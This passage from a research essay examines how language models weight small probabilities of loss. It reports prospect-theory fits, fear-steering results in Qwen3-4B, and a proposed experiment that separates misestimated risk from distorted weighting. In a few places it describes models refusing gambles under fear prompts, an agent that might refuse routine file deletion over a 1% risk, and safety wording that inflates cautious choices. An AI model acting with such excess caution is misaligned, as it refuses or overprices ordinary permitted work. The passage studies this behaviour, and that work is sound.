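Both models usually took the gamble with the rare loss and declined the one with the rare gain, the opposite of what they would do if they overweighted rare events. Psychologists have long found the same reversal in people, who tend to overweight rare events when they read the odds and underweight them when they learn the odds from experience.

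The models seem to have reached this result by mostly picking whichever option had the higher payoff in the previous round. Always following that rule would mean choosing the gamble with the rare loss 90% of the time. Across the study's four tasks, the models' choices matched the rule in 78% to 91% of rounds on average, compared with 67% for people. After a 10-point loss, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then mostly went back to it. They did so even when the prompt listed the complete history, although they had to answer with a single character and so had no room to work out an average.

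Ge and colleagues also tested a simpler form of learning in their experiment with stated odds. The models read a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, then chose once. The table shows γ under the two versions of prospect theory they fitted.

| Subject | γ, main fit | γ, alternative fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 1.24 |
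| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.98 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.72 | 2.51 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.83 |

In the main fit, the three reasoning models at the top of the table have a γ of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 when the prompt stated the odds. Their choices with stated odds were also compatible with a γ of 1, so they may not have distorted those odds, and the difference doesn't establish that reading outcomes corrected a distortion. The estimates from the histories are probably more informative, because they are based on 48 basic questions instead of six. For GPT-5.1, the main fit's 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 1.02.

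The conversational models' estimates are not reliable enough to show whether these models overweight or underweight small chances. DeepSeek-Chat appears to overweight them heavily in one fit and underweight them heavily in the other. For the four conversational models, the main fit's predictions correlated with the actual choices at only 0.45 to 0.58.

### Whether one bias could produce both patterns

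A model might overweight a rare loss when it reads the odds but neglect the same loss when it learns from outcomes. A fixed weighting curve can't explain this if the model applies it to the true probability in both cases. In the gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10, a model with a γ of 0.69 that counts points at face value gives the loss a weight of 0.17. The loss is then worth −1.7 points and the gain about 0.77, so the model should decline whether it reads the odds or learns from outcomes.

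The two patterns are compatible if the model applies the curve to its own estimate. With the same γ, it would take the gamble whenever it estimated the chance of the loss at less than about 3.4%. A model that considered only the last five rounds would see no loss in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), and might then estimate a chance close to zero. It would appear to underweight the rare loss even though its curve overweights small probabilities. Neglect of rare events in repeated choices therefore doesn't show that a model's decision weights are accurate.

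Limited experience is a greater problem at 1%. Even with perfect recall, a model will see no loss in 82% of histories with 20 outcomes and in 37% of those with 100. If one loss appears among 20 outcomes, the observed rate is 5%. Paying $5 to avoid a $100 loss would then match the observed rate, so the experimenter should compare the model's price with that rate as well as the true 1%.

Because of this difference, an agent that has deleted old files 50 times without a complaint could become careless, but the same agent might refuse to delete files if the prompt mentioned a 1% chance that someone still needed them.

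### Steering a model towards fear

When an outcome provokes strong emotion, people can focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. An ordinary weighting curve still rises with the probability. With a γ of 0.69, the premium for a possible $100 loss goes from $3.97 at 1% to about $17 at 10%. Under complete neglect, the premium would be the same at both probabilities. It might be $10, for example, which is ten times the expected loss at 1% and equal to the expected loss at 10%. A single price at 1% is therefore not enough to identify probability neglect.

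Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried to produce emotional distortions in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. They estimated its weighting curve from choices between a sure gain and a chance of a larger one, using a function with two parameters:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p. A lower α gives the typical human curve, which overweights small chances and underweights large ones. Raising β lowers the whole curve. If α is 1 and β is 3, for example, a 90% chance counts as 73% and a 10% chance as 0.1%.

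Without steering, the curve was close to a straight line, and the model showed little loss aversion. But it strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. A model can therefore use stated probabilities accurately and still avoid options whose odds it doesn't know. This could make an agent cautious in practice even if it doesn't distort small probabilities.

The researchers steered the model towards fear either by describing an emotional state in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity. When fear was prompted, the model refused almost every gamble and gave even a high chance of winning a low weight. Internal steering had a milder effect, reducing the weight on small and moderate chances of winning but leaving the weight on large ones close to normal.

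These curves concern gains, so they don't directly measure how the model weights a small chance of loss. The nearest equivalent is a small chance of missing a gain. If a 99% chance of winning gets a weight of 90%, the 1% chance of winning nothing effectively gets 10%. Inducing fear through prompts produced this kind of distortion, but internal steering largely didn't.

The result for prompted fear is also doubtful because a model that refuses nearly every gamble never shows the sure amount at which it would switch to the gamble, so the fitted curve depends on the range of amounts offered. The model may also have been playing a role. In the researchers' illustration of its reasoning, the model works out that gambling is better and then adds, "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". A model that reasons this way weighs the odds correctly and then follows what it interprets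 as an instruction.

In gambles with an even chance of gaining or losing money, internal steering made the model accept a possible loss, however small, only if the gain exceeded some minimum. If it required the same minimum gain when the chance of loss was 1%, it would overpay to avoid remote risks in a way that no weighting curve describes. That would be closer to probability neglect, but the researchers tested these gambles only at 50%.

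## An experiment that separates the causes

A model that pays up to $3.97 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100 may estimate the chance correctly but give it a decision weight of about 4%, which is what a γ of 0.69 produces if the model values money linearly. Another model that pays up to $3.90 may weight probabilities correctly but estimate the chance at 3.9%. The seven-cent difference is too small to show which error each model makes, even though the first needs a correction to how it weights probabilities and the second to how it estimates them.

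The proposed experiment would measure the same premium under several conditions, each of which removes one possible cause, and then fit a single model of choice to all the answers.

### What each factor rules out

The cheapest addition is to repeat the question at other probabilities. These four models pay almost the same premium at 1% but differ elsewhere:

| The model | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
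| Weights probabilities with a γ of 0.69 | $0.84 | $3.97 | $45.40 | $94.51 |
| Multiplies the odds of harm by about four (a = 1.39) | $0.40 | $3.90 | $80.06 | $99.75 |
| Pulls its estimates towards 50% (b = 0.7) | $0.79 | $3.85 | $50.00 | $96.15 |
| Counts the loss as 3.9 times as large | $0.39 | $3.90 | $195.00 | $386.10 |

The 50% question identifies the model that multiplies the odds and the one that exaggerates the loss. But the weighting model and the one that pulls its estimates towards 50% stay within $5 of each other at every probability, so no range of probabilities will separate them reliably.

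Stating the odds separates the causes. In one version of the task, the model decides whether to insure a parcel and must estimate the chance that it goes missing. In the other, the prompt adds that 1 in 100 such parcels do. If the premium the model will pay falls from about $3.90 to $1, the model was overestimating the risk. The rates should come from real records, because a wrong estimate of an invented rate isn't evidence of poor calibration. The experimenter also asks for the model's estimate in a separate conversation, then presents it as the stated odds in a third version of the task. If the model pays the same premium as it did without stated odds, the estimate it reported is probably the one it uses when deciding.

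The experiment also needs to pair each loss with a matching gain, to distinguish a general distortion of small probabilities from a special concern about losses. Both need a riskless version that requires the same calculation, to check the model's arithmetic.

Wording is a separate factor because training may have taught the model to be careful about certain subjects rather than certain odds. A neutral prompt might describe a $100 replacement cost, and a safety-related one a security incident that costs $100 to fix. Both should specify that the $100 covers all the harm, and neither should forbid anything, unlike the warnings in Xiao's test. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports another test of wording, in which researchers asked seven models for advice and stated the same probability as a gain or a loss. Changing the framing changed the category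 of the recommendation in about a third of matched sets of high-stakes prompts.

The remaining factors are how much the model may reason and which checkpoint is tested. If a premium of $3.97 falls to $1 once the model can work through the problem, the overpayment came from answering too quickly. A settled attitude to risk should persist despite the extra reasoning, and a bad estimate may too, because thinking for longer doesn't supply missing facts. Comparing checkpoints shows when a pattern first appears, but it can't show which part of the decision changed unless each checkpoint is tested under all the other conditions.

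The main grid has three tasks (a gamble with stated odds, a gamble without them and a riskless mirror), each with losses and gains, two kinds of wording and five probabilities (0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 99%). That makes 60 premiums for each combination of checkpoint and reasoning level. The base model can only answer immediately, while three later checkpoints can each answer with no reasoning, a little or a lot, so there are ten combinations and 600 premiums in total.

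### What each cause predicts

Except in the last column, the table shows how much each model would pay to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100 or to get a 1% chance of winning $100. The wording is neutral unless otherwise stated in the heading.

| The model | Loss, no odds stated | Loss, odds stated | Gain, odds stated | Riskless mirror | Stated loss, safety wording | Stated 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
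| Follows expected value | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Overestimates harm (a = 1.39) | $3.90 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Distorts probabilities when there is a risk | $3.97 | $3.97 | $3.97 | $1.00 | $3.97 | $45.40 |
| Makes the same distortion in any such calculation | $3.97 | $3.97 | $3.97 | $3.97 | $3.97 | $45.40 |
| Distorts only probabilities of loss | $3.97 | $3.97 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $3.97 | $45.40 |
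| Counts a possible loss four times | $4.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $200.00 |
| Does so only when the subject is safety | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $50.00 |
| Prefers the cautious option at any odds | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0.25 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $200.00 |
| Overestimates harm and distorts probabilities | $9.54 | $3.97 | $3.97 | $1.00 | $3.97 | $45.40 |
| Distorts probabilities and counts safety harms twice | $3.97 | $3.97 | $3.97 | $1.00 | $7.93 | $45.40 |

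Every row has a different pattern, but seven of the ten models would pay $3.97 or $4.00 to avoid the 1% loss when the prompt states the odds. A single gamble with stated odds therefore can't identify a cause. An experimenter also shouldn't stop at the first cause that fits, because causes can combine. Fixing the estimates of the model that pays $9.54 would still leave it paying almost four times the expected loss.

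 Two of the models would pay $200 at even odds, so the prices on offer have to go above $100.

### The choice model

The full model follows the decision from the evidence to the answer. When the prompt states the odds, q equals p. When it doesn't, the model's estimate follows the log-odds line:

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

The estimate then becomes a decision weight:

w(q) = q^γ / (q^γ + (1 − q)^γ)^(1/γ)

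The weight and the size of the loss L determine the premium C:

C = h × L × w(q)^(1/σ)

Here h is how many times over the model counts the possible loss, and is 1 if the model takes the dollar figure at face value. Finally, the model sees a price x and either pays it or keeps the gamble:

Z = s × ln(C / x) + c ± o

P(pay) = g + (1 − g − ℓ) / (1 + e^(−Z))

The number s is decisiveness, c is a plain preference for the cautious option, and o is a preference for whichever option comes first, added when paying comes first and subtracted when it comes second. A share g of answers are to pay whatever the price, and a share ℓ are to refuse whatever the price. For gains, h is dropped, x is a sure amount, and the ratio inside the logarithm is inverted, so that Z describes the choice of the sure amount. The mirror has its own γ, and it has no c because neither of its options is risky.

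*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) also fits preferences together with lapses and inconsistency. It argues that errors of reasoning can look like preferences if the fit assumes perfect choices. The logistic curve suits language models particularly well because of a result in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026). The paper proves that the rule for turning a model's internal scores into next-word probabilities is exactly the logit model that economists use for choices. The scores correspond to utility, and a setting called temperature determines the amount of noise. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of an immediate answer, so every condition needs the same temperature.

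Each term needs data that the other terms can't explain equally well:

| Term | Data that identify it |
|---|---|
| a and b (estimate) | Separate questions about the probability, at several true rates |
| γ (weight) | Stated odds from 0.1% to 99% |
| σ (value of money) | Gambles that vary the amounts and hold the probability fixed |
| h (extra cost of the loss) | Losses that cost too much at every probability, with normal prices for gains |
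| c (plain caution) | Losses that cost too much and gains that fetch too little, by the same factor |
| s, g and ℓ (noise) | Prices well above and below the premium |
| o (order) | The same question with the options swapped |

The term c needs the most care because it could not be separated from h using losses alone. It multiplies the price at which the model switches by e^(c/s) for losses and divides it by the same factor for gains. Research on people has a similar problem. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, point out that someone who rejects an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 may dislike losses or may just dislike gambles. When the researchers estimated λ twice for the same people, from random halves of a large set of choices, a person's rank in one half was unrelated to their rank in the other.

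Caution might also add a fixed number of dollars to the premium instead of multiplying it. A few gambles at ten times the stakes would test this, because a fixed $3 margin raises the premium to four times an expected loss of $1 but only 1.3 times an expected loss of $10. Estimating λ requires some gambles that offer both a possible gain and a possible loss. *Theory as data compression* (2026) omits λ from its fits because its experiments had no such gambles.

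### An invented example

The numbers below are invented premiums for one model at two checkpoints, to show how the analysis works. The stake is $100 and the true chance of loss is 1%, except where the table lists a different one. Assume a separate test found a σ of 1.

| Condition | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, odds stated | $2.40 | $2.35 |
| Gain, odds stated | $2.30 | $2.35 |
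| Riskless mirror of the loss | $1.05 | $1.00 |
| 50% loss, odds stated | $48 | $49 |
| Loss, no odds stated | $2.45 | $4.70 |
| Model's estimate of the chance | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Loss, odds stated, safety wording | $2.45 | $4.80 |
| 50% loss, odds stated, safety wording | $49 | $99 |
| Loss, no odds stated, safety wording | $2.50 | $9.40 |

The model prices the mirror at about $1 at both checkpoints, so it does the arithmetic correctly. With stated odds and neutral wording, it pays about $2.35 for both losses and gains. This implies a γ of about 0.81 and rules out a plain preference for caution, which would have made the two prices differ. The same γ predicts a premium of $48.48 at even odds, close to the invented figures. These four rows barely change between the checkpoints, so the distortion came from SFT or the base model rather than from preference training.

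When the odds aren't stated, the premium nearly doubles after preference training, from $2.45 to $4.70. The model's higher estimate of the chance of loss, now 2.4%, accounts for the whole increase, because a γ of 0.81 gives a 2.4% chance a weight of 0.047, which corresponds to a premium of $4.70.

Safety wording, by contrast, roughly doubles the premium at both 1% and 50%, even when the prompt states the odds. This suggests that h is about 2. If the wording had instead lowered γ enough to produce the $4.80 premium at 1%, the premium at 50% would have been about $44, not $99.

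The experimenter leaves the last row out of the fit and uses it as a test. If safety wording doesn't alter the estimate, the fitted model predicts a premium of about $9.60 after preference training (2.04 × $4.70), and the invented answer is $9.40. Preference training didn't change γ, but someone who had measured only this row might have concluded from the rise in premium, from $2.50 to $9.40, that it had taught the language model to overweight small probabilities. Telling the language model the true odds would roughly halve its premium but leave the rest of the excess.

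### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a model gives a 1% chance a weight of 1% or 2.4%, which is close to the value for a γ of 0.81. If the model takes money at face value, the break-even premium is $1.00 or $2.40. The most informative single price to test is $1.55, the geometric mean of the two. How often a model with each weight would pay that price depends on its decisiveness. The sample sizes below give a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

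| Decisiveness s | Pays half its premium | Pays $1.55, weight 1% / 2.4% | Answers to test one premium | Answers in each of two conditions | Answers in each of four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% of the time | 29% / 71% | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| 1 | 67% | 39% / 61% | 54 | 108 | 216 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 45% / 55% | 219 | 437 | 874 |

The last column matters most because the main questions require comparing changes. To test whether preference training raised the premium more under safety wording than under neutral wording, the experimenter has to combine four premiums, each with its own error. At a decisiveness of 1, the full grid would take 600 × 216 = 129,600 answers.

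These figures are a minimum because they assume that the answers are independent and that the experimenter already knows everything except the premium. From hundreds of answers to one prompt, the experimenter learns mostly how the model responds to that prompt, so ten wordings with 22 answers each are better than one wording with 219. When an open model answers immediately, the experimenter can read the choice probabilities from its internal scores, as Buchanan and Foster did, and put all the effort into varying the prompts instead of sampling repeatedly. Answers that follow reasoning still need sampling.

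Estimating every parameter at once takes more data. *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies* (Broomell, Sloman and He, 2026) examines an earlier experiment in which each person made 138 choices. For one person with a γ of 0.72 and a λ of 1.35, the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting any departure from undistorted choice. That chance also depended on which gambles were used, ranging from 29% to 61% across new sets of 138 drawn at random from the same collection.

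### Testing the analysis before collecting data

A parameter recovery test shows whether the analysis can find a cause that is known to be present. The experimenter simulates a model with the parameters in each row of the table of predictions, generates as many answers as the real experiment will collect, and fits the full choice model to them. Repeating this a thousand times for each row shows how often the analysis finds the right cause and which wrong causes it finds instead. If the analysis finds distorted probabilities in more than about 5% of the simulated models that follow expected value, the design needs different gambles or more answers.

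The simulations should cover indecisive models as well as consistent ones. Broomell and colleagues simulated a simple chooser whose exponent on money was 0.3. The average estimate was 0.30 with consistent choices but rose to 0.59 with noisier ones, even though the fitted model had the correct form. In this design, a similar error in σ would carry over to γ, since the premium depends on both. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a similar problem in an earlier recovery test of prospect theory, where loss aversion was hard to estimate because it was correlated with the exponent for losses.

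### Choosing the prices

An adaptive method chooses each price based on the model's earlier answers. The simplest, a staircase, raises the price after the model pays and lowers it after the model refuses, so the prices cluster around the premium. This is efficient if the premium is the only unknown. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* warns that a staircase may cover too narrow a range to estimate decisiveness as well, and reports that as few as three fixed levels can be enough.

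More elaborate methods start from a prior, a set of initial beliefs about the parameters, and choose the question whose answer should be most informative. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) does this for a response curve much like the one above, with a threshold, a slope and separate rates for guesses and lapses. In simulations in *Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2024), adaptive questions still beat other designs at estimating parameters when the prior was wrong. But when the aim was to decide between rival models, a wrong prior could bias the choice towards the wrong one, and adaptive questions made the problem worse.

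A sensible compromise is to use a short staircase to find each premium roughly, then collect the main data at fixed prices of a quarter, half, one, two and four times that amount. Answers at a few extreme prices would provide estimates of g and ℓ. The comparison of causes would then use questions chosen without a prior. Adaptive methods save the most when each answer takes a lot of time or effort, as with people who tire or models that reason for several minutes.

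### Failures to guard against

A model may recognise a textbook gamble and repeat either the answer people famously give or the one a textbook calls rational. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk with gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) goes further and uses lotteries over invented units called Tenits and Tanas. It also shows models the results of loss aversion studies before they choose, which directly tests how far they imitate what they have read. An experimenter could use both methods, with unfamiliar units in some prompts and a description of human overweighting in others. If the description changes the premium greatly, the original answers may also come partly from remembered research.

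Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option could change the value a model attached to it, but that this affected choices only near indifference. A premium is by definition a point of indifference, so option order is especially likely to affect this experiment. Each order therefore needs the same number of answers, and the fit needs the term o. Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a clearly inferior third option could change the strength of preference between the other two, so an option such as "ask the user" should appear in every condition or in none.

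Rounding can affect prices as well as probabilities. A model that gives prices only in whole dollars can't give a premium of $2.35. Asking whether it would accept a single stated price avoids the need for it to name an amount. Less round stakes, such as $87 or $140, make rounding easier to spot.

The range of a price list can produce answers that look like preferences. If a list runs from $0 to $8 and the model picks the middle, its premium will be $4, almost exactly what a γ of 0.69 predicts. If it picks the middle of a list from $0 to $20, its premium will be $10. Other questions in the same conversation may also affect the answer. Walasek and colleagues report that people's willingness to take the same gamble changed greatly with the range of gains and losses in the other questions. Offering one price per conversation removes both problems.

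The experiment needs a rule for counting refusals before it begins. Suppose the model pays in 40 of 100 answers, keeps the gamble in 20 and declines to choose in 40. The rate of paying is 67% if the analysis drops the refusals, as Ge and colleagues did with invalid answers, 80% if it counts them as caution and 40% if it counts them as keeping the gamble. Reporting all three rates shows how much the result depends on the rule. The rule matters most for safety wording, which may make the model decline to answer rather than pay more. In the study of advice from seven models, changes in wording mostly moved recommendations to or from an uncertain answer and seldom reversed them.

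Hypothetical stakes are the hardest problem to remove, because a model has no money to lose. The experimenter can give losses a consequence inside a task, for example by letting an agent give up part of a limited budget of tool calls to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100 of them. The budget should be much larger than 100 calls, or a loss could ruin the task and justify giving up many calls to avoid it. Parameters fitted to simple gambles still may not predict what the agent does in such a task. Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently predict what models did in three games about shared resources, whereas parameters fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. They studied concern for other players and the environment rather than risk, but the same check applies here. If the parameters fitted to gambles can't predict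 how the agent protects its tool calls, they describe little beyond its answers to questions about gambles.

### A reduced version for closed models

Developers of closed models don't release their checkpoints, and an outside researcher often can't read the probabilities of the possible answers. The rest of the design still works. A small version needs seven premiums:

- a 1% loss, a 1% gain and a riskless mirror, all with stated odds and neutral wording;
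- a 50% loss with stated odds and neutral wording;
- a 1% loss without stated odds, together with the model's own estimate;
- a 1% loss and a 50% loss with stated odds and safety wording.

At two reasoning settings and 216 answers per premium, the experiment requires 3,024 answers, plus the separate questions about probability. The conditions should run in random order over a few days, because the developer may update the model during that time.

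The small version can distinguish an inflated estimate from a distorted weight, an exaggerated loss or an error in arithmetic. But it uses only two probabilities, so its results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the weighting curve, and it can't separate an estimate shifted towards harm from one pulled towards 50%. Adding unstated risks of 10% and 50% would help separate these two errors.

Testing only a released model also can't show which stage of training caused a bias. If the model counts safety harms twice, it might have learned this from raters, SFT examples or its pretraining text. Hidden instructions or a filter around the model could have the same effect. A distortion that affects gains and losses alike would fit human habits in the pretraining text, but SFT could have taught it too. Comparing the developer's successive releases doesn't isolate the cause, because more than one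 stage may have changed between them.

Some reasoning models also can't answer without reasoning first. For them, the experiment can't show whether extra reasoning has corrected a distortion or whether there was none to correct.
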